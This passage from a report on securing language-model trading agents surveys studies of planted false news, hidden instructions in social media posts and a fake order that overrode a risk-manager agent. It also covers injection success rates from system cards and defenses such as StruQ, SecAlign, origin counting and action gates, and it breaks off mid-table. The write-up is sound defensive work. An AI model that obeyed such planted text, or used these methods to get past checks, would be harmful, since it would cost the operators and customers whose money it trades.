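for every possible attack that plants up to *k*′ passages among those the system reads. The attacker may write anything, put the planted passages at the top of the search results and know exactly how the defense works. This is much stronger than showing that a few known attacks fail.

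Using the small open model Mistral-7B, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions when one of ten passages was planted. Without an attack, the same system answered 81% correctly. For short-answer questions about recent news, they could guarantee correct answers to 38%. In tests with actual attacks, the defense lowered the attacks' success rates to 15% or less, from more than 90% in the worst cases. The defended system took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as an ordinary one.

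The guarantee holds only if the attacker can plant a limited number of passages and the genuine passages that contain the answer outnumber them. When five of the ten passages were planted, the guarantee covered no questions. The main results also assume that the attacker adds passages without changing genuine ones. Computing the guarantee requires the correct answer, so an operator can measure it on past questions but cannot use it to certify a new headline.

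These assumptions are less likely to hold for breaking news. If three real newspapers repeat one false post, four items carry the claim even though the attacker wrote only one, and all four must count toward the limit *k*′.

The other difficulty is that nobody publishes an article saying that police did not arrest a chief executive last night. If the system ignores articles that don't mention an arrest, a single planted report decides the vote. RobustRAG has this weakness too, since it lowers its keyword threshold when few passages offer an answer. If the system instead counts those articles as votes against the claim, they will outvote the first true report of an arrest. Neither rule distinguishes a planted report from a true one that other outlets haven't covered yet, so the agent has to wait to see whether the outlets that would be expected to cover a real arrest do so.

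### One planted article and five

Lu and Zhang tested isolate-then-aggregate on their news forecasters. The system made one forecast from each article it kept and one with no article, then took the median. The table compares this with their ordinary forecaster, which read all the articles together.

| Planted articles | Average shift, no defense | Average shift, with defense | Forecasts moved across 50%, no defense | Forecasts moved across 50%, with defense |
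|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 13 points | 3 points | 56% | 18% |
| Five | 21 points | 13 points | 74% | 52% |

The defense worked well against one adversarial article. The forecast crossed the threshold 18% of the time, only slightly more than the 12–13% that occurred by chance. Five articles usually gave the attacker a majority, because the median was taken over only about seven forecasts.

The method also made forecasts more accurate when there was no attack. The average squared error fell from 0.250 to 0.222, because these small models tended to raise their estimates whenever they read more articles, regardless of their content. Isolation is therefore worth using even where attacks are rare. But writing four more articles takes an attacker very little effort, so the system needs to limit how many votes it counts from one origin.

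Lu and Zhang recommend checking that sources have independent origins and being more uncertain when they disagree. A median of 50% could mean that every article left the answer uncertain, or that half strongly supported one answer and half the other. For a trading agent, the second case is a reason to place no order.

### Teams of agents reading one feed

A team of language models with different roles may not provide a second opinion. Wang and Saxena tested three team designs against their single agent, giving all of them the same news and final trading instructions.

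In the linear design, a news analyst passes a report to a risk evaluator, who passes an assessment to the trader. In the star design, three analysts cover fundamentals, technical indicators and sentiment, and an aggregator combines their reports for the trader. In the debate design, three analysts exchange views over two rounds and the trader reads the whole discussion. Each design received five planted texts on eight stocks, with five runs of each. Any change in the trader's action counted as a successful attack, but a change in quantity alone did not.

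| Planted text | Single agent | Linear | Star | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| A claim that opinion has turned | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| A one-sided selection of indicators | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
| Several supposed sources that agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **All** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

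The false story appeared in at least one analyst's output in every run, even in the star design. There, the aggregator compared it with the other reports and passed on a cautious summary, so the trader usually did nothing. In the debate, the analysts repeated the story to one another until it looked like a shared conclusion.

These figures compare each team with what the single agent would have done without an attack. Comparing each team with its own normal decision instead gives rates of 31% for linear, 10% for star and 84% for debate, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

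The star result is less conclusive about breaking news. Without an attack, the star team and the single agent each traded on only one of the eight stocks. Wang and Saxena take this as evidence that the team does not resist attacks merely by trading less. But the unaltered news included no true report of a sudden arrest. An aggregator that hedges on a false arrest report may also hedge on a true one, and how often it would do so is unknown.

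### What happened when the analysts voted

*Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, by Na and colleagues, covers more trading days and more ways of combining reports. They tested Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced the exact trade the attacker wanted, and they left out days when the system would have made that trade anyway.

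Their first experiment used a pipeline of analysts, researchers, a trader and a risk manager, with GPT-4.1 in the main roles. They attacked each role in a different way.

| Role attacked | Attack | Success when the target was a sale | Success when the target was a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | False articles, one in ten | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | Hidden instructions in one post in ten | 29.8% | 24.0% |
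| Researcher | New instructions to argue for one side | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | New instructions to do the opposite of the analysis | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | A fake order suspending the risk rules | 95.5% | 98.9% |

Only the first two attacks come through the information feed. The other three require access to the system itself, so the table doesn't rank the roles by how easily an outsider could manipulate them. The risk manager result is still useful for design because that role made the final decision, so one successful attack on it bypassed everything the other roles had done. A second check after the final decision should therefore not be another language model reading the same text.

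When the target was a purchase, raising the share of false articles in the news from 10% to 80% increased the attacker's success rate only from 19.1% to 30.6%. The other analysts' data and the later roles probably limited the effect. With hidden instructions in social media posts, the success rate did not rise steadily as the attacker added more.

In a second experiment, Na and colleagues used three analysts, who covered market data, social media and news. They attacked one analyst at a time and varied only how the three reports were combined into a decision. One design took a majority vote. Another let analysts revise their reports after reading the others', then averaged the results. A third passed the reports along in a chain, and a fourth had a single agent combine all three. The table gives success rates for the two feed attacks.

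| Model and target | Analyst attacked | Vote | Revision | Chain | Single decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, sell | News | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4.1, sell | Social media | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | News | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1, buy | Social media | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3, sell | News | 4.1% | 29.0% | 23.2% | 16.7% |
| Qwen3, sell | Social media | 11.3% | 15.5% | 4.9% | 7.6% |
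| Qwen3, buy | News | 43.4% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3, buy | Social media | 68.6% | 85.7% | 65.5% | 86.0% |

With GPT-4.1, voting almost eliminated false sales but was the worst design against false purchases because of the margin rule. When one of three analysts is under attack, the vote is safe only if both honest analysts vote against the attacker. On 44.6% of the days when an attacker could try for a purchase, at least one honest analyst was already voting to buy, and the planted news supplied the second vote. That share closely matches the attack's success rate of 44.2%.

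Less encouragingly, the rates for false sales are also low because the system rarely trades, which makes it hard to push into trading. Without an attack, the GPT-4.1 vote produced a hold on 293 of 305 occasions because the analysts seldom agreed on a trade.

When the attacker reached two of the three analysts, the attack's success rate in causing a purchase rose to 68.7% for both news and social media. It didn't reach 100%, because an attacked analyst doesn't always give the answer the attacker wants.

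In the revision design, analysts read each other's work before they vote, which can make false news more effective. With Qwen3, false news caused a sale 29.0% of the time under revision, compared with 16.7% under the single decider. Na and colleagues suggest that the false report spread to the other analysts instead of being diluted. With GPT-4.1, however, false news was least likely to cause a purchase under revision, so the effect depends on the model. The Qwen3 figures for purchases are less certain because Qwen3 already chose to buy on most days, which left only 45 to 106 usable cases per design.

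Another attack rewrote the market analyst's instructions. When the attacker wanted a sale and the agents ran on GPT-4.1, this succeeded 55.7% of the time under the single decider and 0.3% under the vote. When the attacker wanted a purchase, every team did better, averaged over all three attacks, than one agent given the same data. With GPT-4.1, the attacks succeeded 29% to 48% of the time against the teams, compared with 70% against the single agent. With Qwen3, they succeeded 60% to 82% of the time against the teams, compared with 88% against the single agent.

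Na and colleagues tried to predict the ranking with a score based only on each design's structure. They assumed that every extra round of combining reports weakens a false signal and that a vote removes it. The score matched the average ranking of the four designs, but its correlation with attack success across individual runs was only 0.18, so knowing the design is a poor substitute for testing it. Repeated runs of the same test differed by about four percentage points on average, so the small gaps in the table are weak evidence of real differences.

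*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems* describes the same five attacks on the same four roles, with six technology stocks, and reports weaknesses in all of them. It looks like an earlier version of this work, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

### When only social media is false

*Contagion on the Trading Floor*, by Sua and colleagues, comes closer to testing separate channels. They simulated trading in Apple shares during November 2021, with one analyst reading social media, another news and a third company fundamentals. The attacker could add posts only to social media, and all the planted posts were strongly negative. The researchers varied the planted share of the posts that the social media analyst read from 15% to 75%.

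The table shows the change in the portfolio's return over the month when three-quarters of the posts were planted, averaged over five runs.

| Design | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −5.4 points | −4.7 points |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −4.4 points | −6.1 points |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −1.4 points | −1.9 points |
| One coordinator looks for good news, one for bad | −1.3 points | −0.9 points |
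| Three coordinators with overlapping views | −0.8 points | −0.7 points |

In the last design, one coordinator compared fundamentals with social media, another compared social media with news, and the third compared news with fundamentals. A final agent had instructions to give more weight to pairs of views that agreed and less to outliers. The coordinator that saw no social media hardly changed its forecast under attack, so the final agent had one view that the planted posts had not influenced.

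Adding analysts was not enough on its own. With Qwen, the team with one coordinator lost more than the single agent at this level of attack. Random posts, half positive and half negative, did little damage with either model, so a steady one-sided campaign is the greater danger.

The experiment covers one stock and one month, and it measures return rather than the share of decisions that changed. Sua and colleagues note that in a falling market, false posts with a negative message might happen to favor the right trade. Their attacker also followed a fixed script and did not try to reach the news analyst.

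### Three analysts are not three sources

In all three studies, some team designs reduced the influence of planted text, and how a team combined its reports mattered more than how many models it had. The best design differed between studies. Wang and Saxena's star design did very well, while the similar single-decider design in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* was often among the worst. The star had a separate trader after the aggregator, and the studies also used different models and definitions of success, so a design's name is not a reliable basis for choosing it.

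Discussion among analysts is the defense with the weakest evidence. In Wang and Saxena's study, debate gave almost no protection, and revision helped some models and hurt others. It is safer to collect each analyst's judgment before any of them sees the others'.

None of these teams corroborates a claim with a second, independent source. In the star design, all three analysts worked from one feed. If that feed contains a false arrest report, the sentiment analyst may read it as bad news and the fundamental analyst as a threat to earnings, but both are interpreting the same report. Using three different models would make their errors less alike without adding a second source for the arrest.

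The other two studies did better by giving their analysts different kinds of data. A price chart can show that investors haven't reacted to a story, and fundamentals can make a claim of sudden insolvency look unlikely, but neither can confirm what police did overnight.

None of the studies tested whether requiring the same claim to appear in separately sourced news feeds would stop a false trade. Wang and Saxena describe this requirement as a stronger form of the idea behind the star design. The odds calculation gives good reason to expect it to help, but there is no measured success rate or false-positive rate to compare with the star's 9%.

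### Counting origins

Different web addresses can carry the same report, so counting addresses is not enough to count separate origins. News Radio 920 AM in Providence and WRKO in Boston are real stations with their own web addresses, and both published *Trump Discloses Stock Trades Before Tariff Pause* (2026). The markup of both pages gives the same iheart.com page as the canonical address, which tells search engines where the main copy is, so the two pages are one report.

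The following procedure counts the separate origins behind a set of articles. It is a proposed design based on the evidence above, and an operator would need to test it.

1. Reduce each item to a company, an event and a date, and group the items that match on all three. An investigation and an arrest are different claims.
2. Record which publisher the origin check confirmed, and when the agent's own software first saw the item. Ignore the date printed on it. In Lu and Zhang's news collection, those dates ran from 1995 to 2029.
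3. Link an item to its source if it credits another report, if its markup names another page as the original, or if much of its wording matches an earlier item.
4. For each item without a link, look for evidence the publisher gathered itself, such as an interview or a court document. If there is none, treat the item as a copy of the earliest one in the group.
5. Count the items that remain without a link. Leave out unconfirmed publishers, and count several outlets with the same owner once.

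For the wording check in step 3, a program can split each article into every run of five consecutive words and compute

*J* = (runs in both articles) / (runs in either article)

A 400-word article has 396 such runs. If two articles of that length share 300 of them, *J* is 300/492, or about 0.61, and one was almost certainly copied from the other, or both from a third. A low score doesn't show that two articles are independent, because a language model can rewrite a story completely. Lu and Zhang's attacker wrote its false articles in eight styles, from a wire brief to an expert roundtable. Step 4 therefore treats an unexplained report as a copy.

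The links should run in one direction, from copy to source. If the program merged everything connected by links, an attacker could make two independent newspapers look like a single origin by publishing a page that credits both. With one-way links, that page counts as a copy and the newspapers still count separately.

A language model can find the credits and quotations in an article, but ordinary code should link articles to their sources and count the independent sources, so that an attacker cannot make an article count as independent just by writing that it is.

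The procedure would link Reuters to CNBC in the case of the tariff headline. It would count the CNBC banner as a copy of the first post on X, because the banner offered no evidence of its own. That post came from an account that no origin check had confirmed as a news publisher. The procedure would therefore count no independent sources, although the claim had appeared in three places.

The operator then has to decide how many origins are enough. The margin rule for votes gives a starting point. If an attacker could fool or take over at most *c* confirmed publishers, the agent should act only when independent confirmations minus independent denials exceed *c*. With *c* set at one, two confirmations are enough only if there are no denials. Denials need the same checks as confirmations, since the second Vinci email was a forged denial. If a false story still gets through, a limit on order size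 enforced outside the model can reduce the damage.

This rule will make the agent late to scoops, which begin with one newspaper. Other papers may repeat the story for hours, crediting the first, without adding evidence. For a small company that only a trade journal covers, a second independent source may never appear, and the agent would have to wait for the company to confirm the story or ignore it. An operator can estimate the cost in advance by replaying past true stories and recording when a second independent source appeared and how much of the price move was left.

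## Choosing and training a model that resists

When a second source takes hours to appear, the agent's model may have to judge the first report by itself. An operator can try to improve that judgment by choosing a different model or by robustness training, which means training a model on attacked examples, or on rules about whom to obey, so that planted text influences it less. Recent models are now quite good at ignoring planted instructions, but there is much less evidence that any of them can resist false news.

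### The same false news on three OpenAI models

Wang and Saxena replayed five of their false texts on GPT-4o-mini, the larger GPT-4o, and GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. Two of the texts made false factual claims, one that the chief executive had been arrested and the other that the finance director had resigned. Each model saw each text three times for each of five stocks, and they counted any change from the model's normal decision as a successful attack.

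| Planted text | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false fact (two texts) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| A claim that opinion has turned | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several supposed sources that agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| **All** | **65%** | **44%** | **45%** |

Each of the three middle rows is based on one text and 15 runs per model, so a 20-percentage-point gap in those rows is a difference of only three runs.

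GPT-4o never acted on the invented indicators or the supposed sources. Wang and Saxena attribute this to conflicts with the real indicators in the same prompt. If a planted text gives a momentum reading of 18 and the market data gives 60, the model can detect the conflict from the prompt alone. The arrest and resignation reports conflicted with nothing in the prompt, and GPT-4o changed its decision in 93% of those runs.

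GPT-5 doesn't fit this explanation well. It should be better than GPT-4o at spotting contradictions, yet the invented indicators changed 60% of its decisions. Some of those changes may be due to chance. Users can't turn down GPT-5's randomness, so Wang and Saxena had to treat the majority decision from three unattacked runs as its normal one. Even so, a stronger model may not always check planted numbers against real ones. Ordinary code can reliably guard against planted numbers by taking indicator readings only from the market data and removing any that appear in the news.

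GPT-5 did better on false facts, which changed 43% of its decisions on average, but the rate varied by stock. The two reports changed about 72% of its decisions on the three stocks it already favored, and none on Apple and Microsoft, where it owned nothing and planned to hold. Because GPT-5 had no Apple or Microsoft shares to sell, it could have believed the reports without acting on them. The cheaper models did trade in that position, however, so GPT-5 may have been more reluctant to bet against a company on one report.

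### What reasoning can check

A model that reasons for longer can compare more of the text it is given. It can find contradictions, such as an article that dates the arrest to a day when, according to a later paragraph, the chief executive was giving a speech. It can also consider how rare such arrests are and wait for confirmation, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with the explosion hoaxes.

The model can't learn from any of this whether the police arrested anyone. In Bayes' rule, reasoning can improve the estimates of the starting odds and of how far a report should shift them, but it doesn't supply another report. If the planted item is the only evidence about the arrest in the prompt, the best a careful model can do is be appropriately uncertain. A search tool could bring in new evidence, unless the attacker also wrote the pages it finds.

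Stronger models are also slower and more expensive. Wang and Saxena put the cost of one GPT-4o-mini decision at about $0.0005, and say that frontier and reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per call. An agent that makes 100 decisions on each of 252 trading days would pay about $13 a year for the small model and between $126 and $1,260 for a stronger one. On a $10,000 account, $1,260 is more than 12% of the capital. Reasoning can also add seconds or minutes to each decision, and the price may move in that time.

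### Results without the warning label

Most of Wang and Saxena's tests put the adversarial marker on the false item, which no real attacker would do. To see how much the marker mattered, they gave four models the 12 news-style texts that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, first marked and at the end of the news, then unmarked and at the top. Each figure covers 108 runs on Apple, Tesla and Nvidia, and only a change between buying, selling and holding counted.

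| Model | Developer | Marked as adversarial, placed last | Unmarked, placed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | OpenAI | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 0% | 46% |

Without the marker, false news changed nearly half of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions. This was still the lowest rate, but an operator who saw only the marked results would have concluded that the model was immune. The texts were also chosen for their effect on GPT-4o-mini, so an attacker who chose texts for their effect on Claude might change more of its decisions.

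The test changed the marker and the position together, so it can't show which mattered more. If the marker was responsible, the result is partly encouraging, because at least one model will discount a news item in response to a warning outside the item. An operator could then attach a warning to every item whose publisher the origin check has not confirmed. But "adversarial" is a much stronger word than "unconfirmed", and GPT-4.1-mini ignored the marker entirely. The test also didn't include true reports under the same marker, and Claude might have ignored those just as completely.

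### What system cards measure

Developers publish safety test results in a system card, which often covers prompt injection. The results usually separate direct attacks, which a user types, from indirect ones, which arrive in a web page, email or other material that a tool fetches. A trading agent's operator needs the indirect figure, which is generally the worse of the two.

GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to OpenAI figures published in October 2026 and reported in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), so about 2.9% of the indirect attacks succeeded. For the earlier GPT-5.6 family, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average indirect success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The drop from 3.77% to about 2.9% between the two Sol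 models looks like progress if OpenAI kept the test the same.

A 2.9% success rate matters more if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 2.87% chance, 24 attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one attack tends to resist similar ones. VentureBeat reports an example from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts would have reached that level after eight. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

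The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. Willison describes another test in which people sent an Opus 4.6 agent about 6,000 emails trying to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. The setting can evidently matter as much as the model, so an operator should look for the test whose setup is closest to the planned agent's, such as one in which the agent reads web pages and calls tools. Willison thinks the developers' training has made these attacks much harder, but still advises against relying on it where an attack could do irreversible damage. A filled order is usually irreversible because the agent can trade back only at the new price.

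Newer models need to be evaluated afresh. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has a section on prompt injection in agents, according to the contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises the model's performance in finance, but skill at financial work does not make a model hard to deceive.

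Prompt injection tests measure whether a model obeys instructions it should ignore, not whether it believes false news. For example, only 2.94% of indirect injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna in OpenAI's tests, but in the separate trading test in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, it sold in 77% of cases after one unsourced line about an SEC investigation. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, which is a good reason to prefer it for an agent that browses the web. But that result is not evidence that fewer than 46% of its trades would change when the news is false.

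### Training a model to ignore planted instructions

Much of the published work on training against prompt injection starts from the idea that a model receives its instructions and the text it should work on as one stream of words, so training has to teach it which part to obey.

StruQ, short for structured queries, puts special markers around each part of the prompt. A filter deletes any copy of those markers from outside text, so an attacker can't forge the start of a new instruction. Developers then train the model on examples that contain attacks. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) explains how to make these examples from an ordinary set of instructions and answers by adding the instruction from one example to the end of another example's data.

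For a news-reading model, an invented example might instruct it to score a headline from one to five, and supply a headline followed by a request to translate a sentence. The right answer is the score. StruQ trains the model to minimize

*L* = −log *p*(*y*₊ | *x*)

where *x* is the attacked prompt, *y*₊ the right answer and *p* the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss *L* shrinks as the right answer becomes more likely.

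Chen and colleagues argue that making the right answer more likely may hardly affect the chance of the particular wrong answer that the attacker wants, because a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces can write 10⁵⁰ different ten-piece answers. A classifier with two labels doesn't have this problem, since making one label more likely makes the other less likely.

Their defense, SecAlign, therefore trains on both answers. The wrong answer, *y*₋, is the one that obeys the planted instruction, which in the invented example is the translation. For each answer *y*, let

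*r*(*y*) = log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)]

where *p*₀ is the probability from a copy of the model saved before this training. SecAlign minimizes

*L* = −log σ(β[*r*(*y*₊) − *r*(*y*₋)])

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.1. The loss shrinks when the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. Comparing each with the saved copy discourages the model from changing more than it needs to. This method, direct preference optimization, is also a common way to train models on human preferences.

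The second example already includes the correct response to its own instruction, so nobody has to write the wrong answers by hand. The training also takes little compute by industry standards. Chen and colleagues adjusted fewer than 0.5% of each model's parameters, using four data-center graphics processors.

The tests of both defenses used two small open models and 208 tasks. An attack counted as successful only if the response began with a word the attacker had chosen. The strongest attacks used a computer search to find wording that would work on the particular model.

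| Model | Strongest attack, no defense | With StruQ | With SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 97% | 45% | 8% |

SecAlign used only simple attacks in training, so these results show that the training carried over to much more sophisticated ones. SecAlign did not lower either model's quality on 805 ordinary tasks, as judged by another language model. StruQ left Mistral's quality unchanged but lowered Llama's win rate against a reference model by about 4.5 percentage points.

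The results may not transfer fully to trading. The test counts an attack as successful when the model begins its reply with the attacker's word, so it would miss an attack that only lowers a sentiment score from four to two, which may be enough to cause a trade. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) also describes attacks designed specifically against these defenses that have since broken them. Chen and colleagues later used an improved version of SecAlign to build an open model with 70 billion parameters, which they describe as more robust than existing commercial defenses, especially in agents.

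OpenAI's instruction hierarchy extends the idea to several levels of authority. The developer's system instructions rank above the user's request, and both rank above text from tools and web pages. When two instructions conflict, training favors the response that follows the higher-ranked one. Unlike SecAlign, the method does not train on examples of the wrong response. OpenAI has not released it, so Chen and colleagues could test it only through GPT-4o-mini, which reportedly uses it. A simple attack that told the model to ignore its instructions succeeded 1% of the time.

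Wang and Saxena's main experiment also used GPT-4o-mini. Planted instructions changed 14% of its trading decisions, and false information changed 62%. Planted instructions succeeded 1% of the time in the simple test above, and in 31% of attacks on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent in AgentDojo. The tests are not directly comparable, but they suggest that training on whom to obey gave the model little protection against false news. The hierarchy doesn't cover a false report of an arrest, for example, because the report doesn't conflict with any instruction.

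Most retail customers can't train their agent's model. In *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025) point out that these methods require the provider to change how it trains the model, and that a model that silently ignores an injection doesn't alert anyone to the attack.

Rennervate is a defense that leaves the model unchanged. A small detector uses the model's attention scores, which measure how strongly each word of the response draws on each word of the input, to find and remove the words of a planted instruction. In the paper's tests, it outperformed 15 other defenses. An operator needs access to the model's internals to use it, which generally means running an open model instead of paying for a hosted one.

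### Training on financial text

Attacks on models that trade on text are older than trading agents. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* describes a 2022 study in which Yong Xie and colleagues attacked three academic models that predicted share prices partly from tweets. The attacker quoted a genuine tweet from an influential account and replaced a word or two with near-synonyms. A program chose the tweet that looked easiest to attack and the word most likely to reverse the prediction.

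In a two-year simulation, a $10,000 portfolio fell to $7,000 even without an attack, and to $3,800 with one. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone used the models directly to trade. The study's main lesson was that a change most readers would overlook could reverse a model's prediction.

Adversarial training is the classic answer to such attacks. It looks for the model settings θ that minimize

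E[max *L*(θ, *x*′, *y*)]

where *x*′ is an altered version of a genuine text, *y* the correct output for the original and E the average over the training texts. For each text, the inner step finds the alteration that causes the largest error, and training then corrects that error. The search is expensive for large language models, with one standard method taking over 30 minutes per example, so SecAlign uses attacks prepared in advance.

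This works in principle whenever the genuine text still determines the right answer. A tweet with a word replaced by a synonym should get the same prediction as the original. A headline with a hidden clause should get the same sentiment score as the visible words alone, and a company's name written in Cyrillic look-alikes should match the same stock, as it already did for o3. A firm could make thousands of pairs of original and altered text from its own archive of headlines without anyone labeling them. For look-alike letters, cleaning the text is simpler than training the model.

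SecAlign can create its training examples automatically because its rule is always to ignore instructions in the data. To create examples that teach a model to ignore false news, someone has to find out which claims are false. A false report of an arrest, for instance, has no genuine original to compare it with. The right response depends on whether the arrest happened, which can't be determined from the text alone.

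Suppose a firm does collect 1,000 false reports and 1,000 true ones, and trains its model to hold on the false ones and trade on the true ones. The model will learn whatever separates the two sets. If a language model wrote all the false reports, the trading model may learn to recognize that writer's style, and Lu and Zhang showed how easily an attacker can change that style. If the two sets look alike, the trading model can only learn to distrust both. The inequality that limits filters also applies to a trained model, as long as it judges each item by its text.

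Neither the defenses described so far for trading agents nor the five that Wang and Saxena propose train the model on false news. A more promising approach would be to train the model to use evidence from outside the text. In one untested design, each report appears twice in the training data, with identical wording but a different label from the origin check. One label shows that the check found a matching company filing, and the right answer is to trade. The other shows that it found no record, and the right answer is to wait. Because the wording is identical, the model can learn when to trade only from the label.

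The label would need the same protection as StruQ's markers, so a filter would have to delete any imitation of it from the incoming news. The firm should test the trained model on events from after its training data ends. Otherwise the model may have memorized famous hoaxes, as Gemini apparently had with the AP tweet. Wang and Saxena also recommend checking that training doesn't weaken the agent's tendency to ignore news about other companies. In their tests, a false report that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions. A model that lost this tendency would be easier to attack.

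### What it costs to doubt true reports

A model trained to discount urgent, unconfirmed reports will miss true ones too, so whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often the model misses true reports or acts on false ones, and how much each error costs.

In the earlier example of a finance director's departure, true news lowers the shares by 6%, and a third of that fall happens before the agent can sell. Suppose the agent holds $16,000 of the shares, which is about what Wang and Saxena's agent spent when a planted text led it to buy. Ignoring a true report then costs $640, and acting on a false one costs $320.

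The table gives the total cost over 100 such reports for three invented models.

| Model | False reports doubted | True reports doubted | Cost if 10 of 100 are false | Cost if 70 of 100 are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every report | 0% | 0% | $3,200 | $22,400 |
| Distrusts urgent wording | 60% | 50% | $30,080 | $18,560 |
| Relies on an origin label | 60% | 5% | $4,160 | $9,920 |

When one report in ten is false, the model that discounts urgent wording costs over nine times as much as the one that acts on every report, because it prevents six bad sales but misses 45 good ones. It costs less only when more than 62.5% of reports are false, which might be true of anonymous posts about a small company but not of a newswire. At the one-in-ten rate, the model that relies on a label also costs slightly more than the one that acts on every report. To match it, the label-based model would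 have to reject no more than about 3% of true reports.

The result changes if the agent is slow. Suppose 90% of the fall has happened before the agent can sell. Ignoring a true report then costs only $96, while acting on a false one costs $864. With ten false reports in 100, the credulous model loses $8,640 and the one that distrusts urgent wording loses $7,776. An agent that is usually late to the news therefore loses little by being skeptical, even if its skepticism is crude.

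A model trained to follow a fixed habit of trading or waiting can't easily account for differences in the price move. It would be more useful to train the model to estimate how likely a report is to be true, and have ordinary code compare that estimate with the price move.

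## Limiting what one item can do to a position

However carefully a system checks its news, some false items will get through and the agent will act on them. An action gate is a check outside the language model that can shrink, delay or block an order. It limits the operator's loss from a false story without having to determine whether the story is true.

The gate is ordinary code between the agent and the broker. The agent proposes an order, and the gate compares it with written limits, using the broker's record of prices, positions and cash. The gate should hold the only copy of the broker login, because an agent with its own login could bypass the gate. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena suggest limits such as no new position above 2% of the portfolio, no trades in restricted stocks and no market orders after hours. Another language model can't do this job reliably.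 Na and colleagues got their fake order past a risk-manager agent more than 95% of the time.

### Matching the size of a trade to the evidence

A position cap can rise with the evidence for a story. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena propose a cap in proportion to a trust score between 0 and 1. The score should come from the checks on an item's origin and corroboration, not from the model's confidence. In simplified notation

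*Q* = *c* × *B* × *t*

where *Q* is the largest change in a position, in dollars, that one item can cause, *B* is the account's buying power, *c* is the share of it that a fully trusted item can move, and *t* is the trust score.

The account in their trading simulation had $20,000 of buying power, half of it borrowed, and a planted text typically led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock. If the operator sets *c* at 25% and an unconfirmed report scores 0.2, the cap is $1,000.

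| | No cap | Cap of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the trade | $16,000 | $1,000 |
| Loss if the price moves 10% the wrong way | $1,600 | $100 |
| Loss as a share of the customer's own $10,000 | 16% | 1% |

If a company filing later confirms the story, the score might rise to 1 and the cap to $5,000. The agent could then buy another $4,000 of stock at the new price.

The cap reduces gains from true news by the same proportion. It can also keep an agent from leaving a bad position. An agent that holds $16,000 of a stock and reads a true report of fraud could sell only $1,000 of it, and a 10% fall would cost $1,500 on the rest. An operator might therefore allow larger sales than purchases, but false bad news could then cause the agent to sell more of its holding.

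The gate must also determine how much of an order depends on the unconfirmed item. If it applied the lowest trust score of anything the model read to the whole order, one anonymous post about Apple would shrink every Apple trade, including those based on a filing. An untested alternative is to run the agent twice, once with all its news and once with only confirmed items, and cap the difference between the two orders. If the agent would buy $3,000 of stock without an anonymous post and $16,000 with it, the post accounts for $13,000. With a cap of $1,000, the gate would send an order for $4,000.

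Wang and Saxena have not tested a cap of this kind, but they expect operators to adopt caps early because a cap needs only an extra check and a small change to the order format. A cap would hardly change the attack success rate as they count it, since 95% of the 2,730 successful attacks in their main test changed the action, for example from holding to buying. A capped agent would still make the wrong trade, but with about 94% less money.

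### Several items, several stocks, several days

A per-item cap alone is easy to defeat. If every false post can add $1,000, an attacker can rebuild the $16,000 position with sixteen posts. At under one cent each, the posts cost less than 16 cents in total.

A cumulative cap, such as $2,000 per stock per day for all unconfirmed news, is the obvious fix, but an attacker can still spread the posts over several stocks or days. The table shows how much stock sixteen false posts can make the agent buy, assuming it doesn't sell any.

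| Limits in force | 16 posts about one stock in one day | 2 posts about each of 8 stocks in one day | 2 posts a day about one stock for 8 days |
|---|---|---|---|
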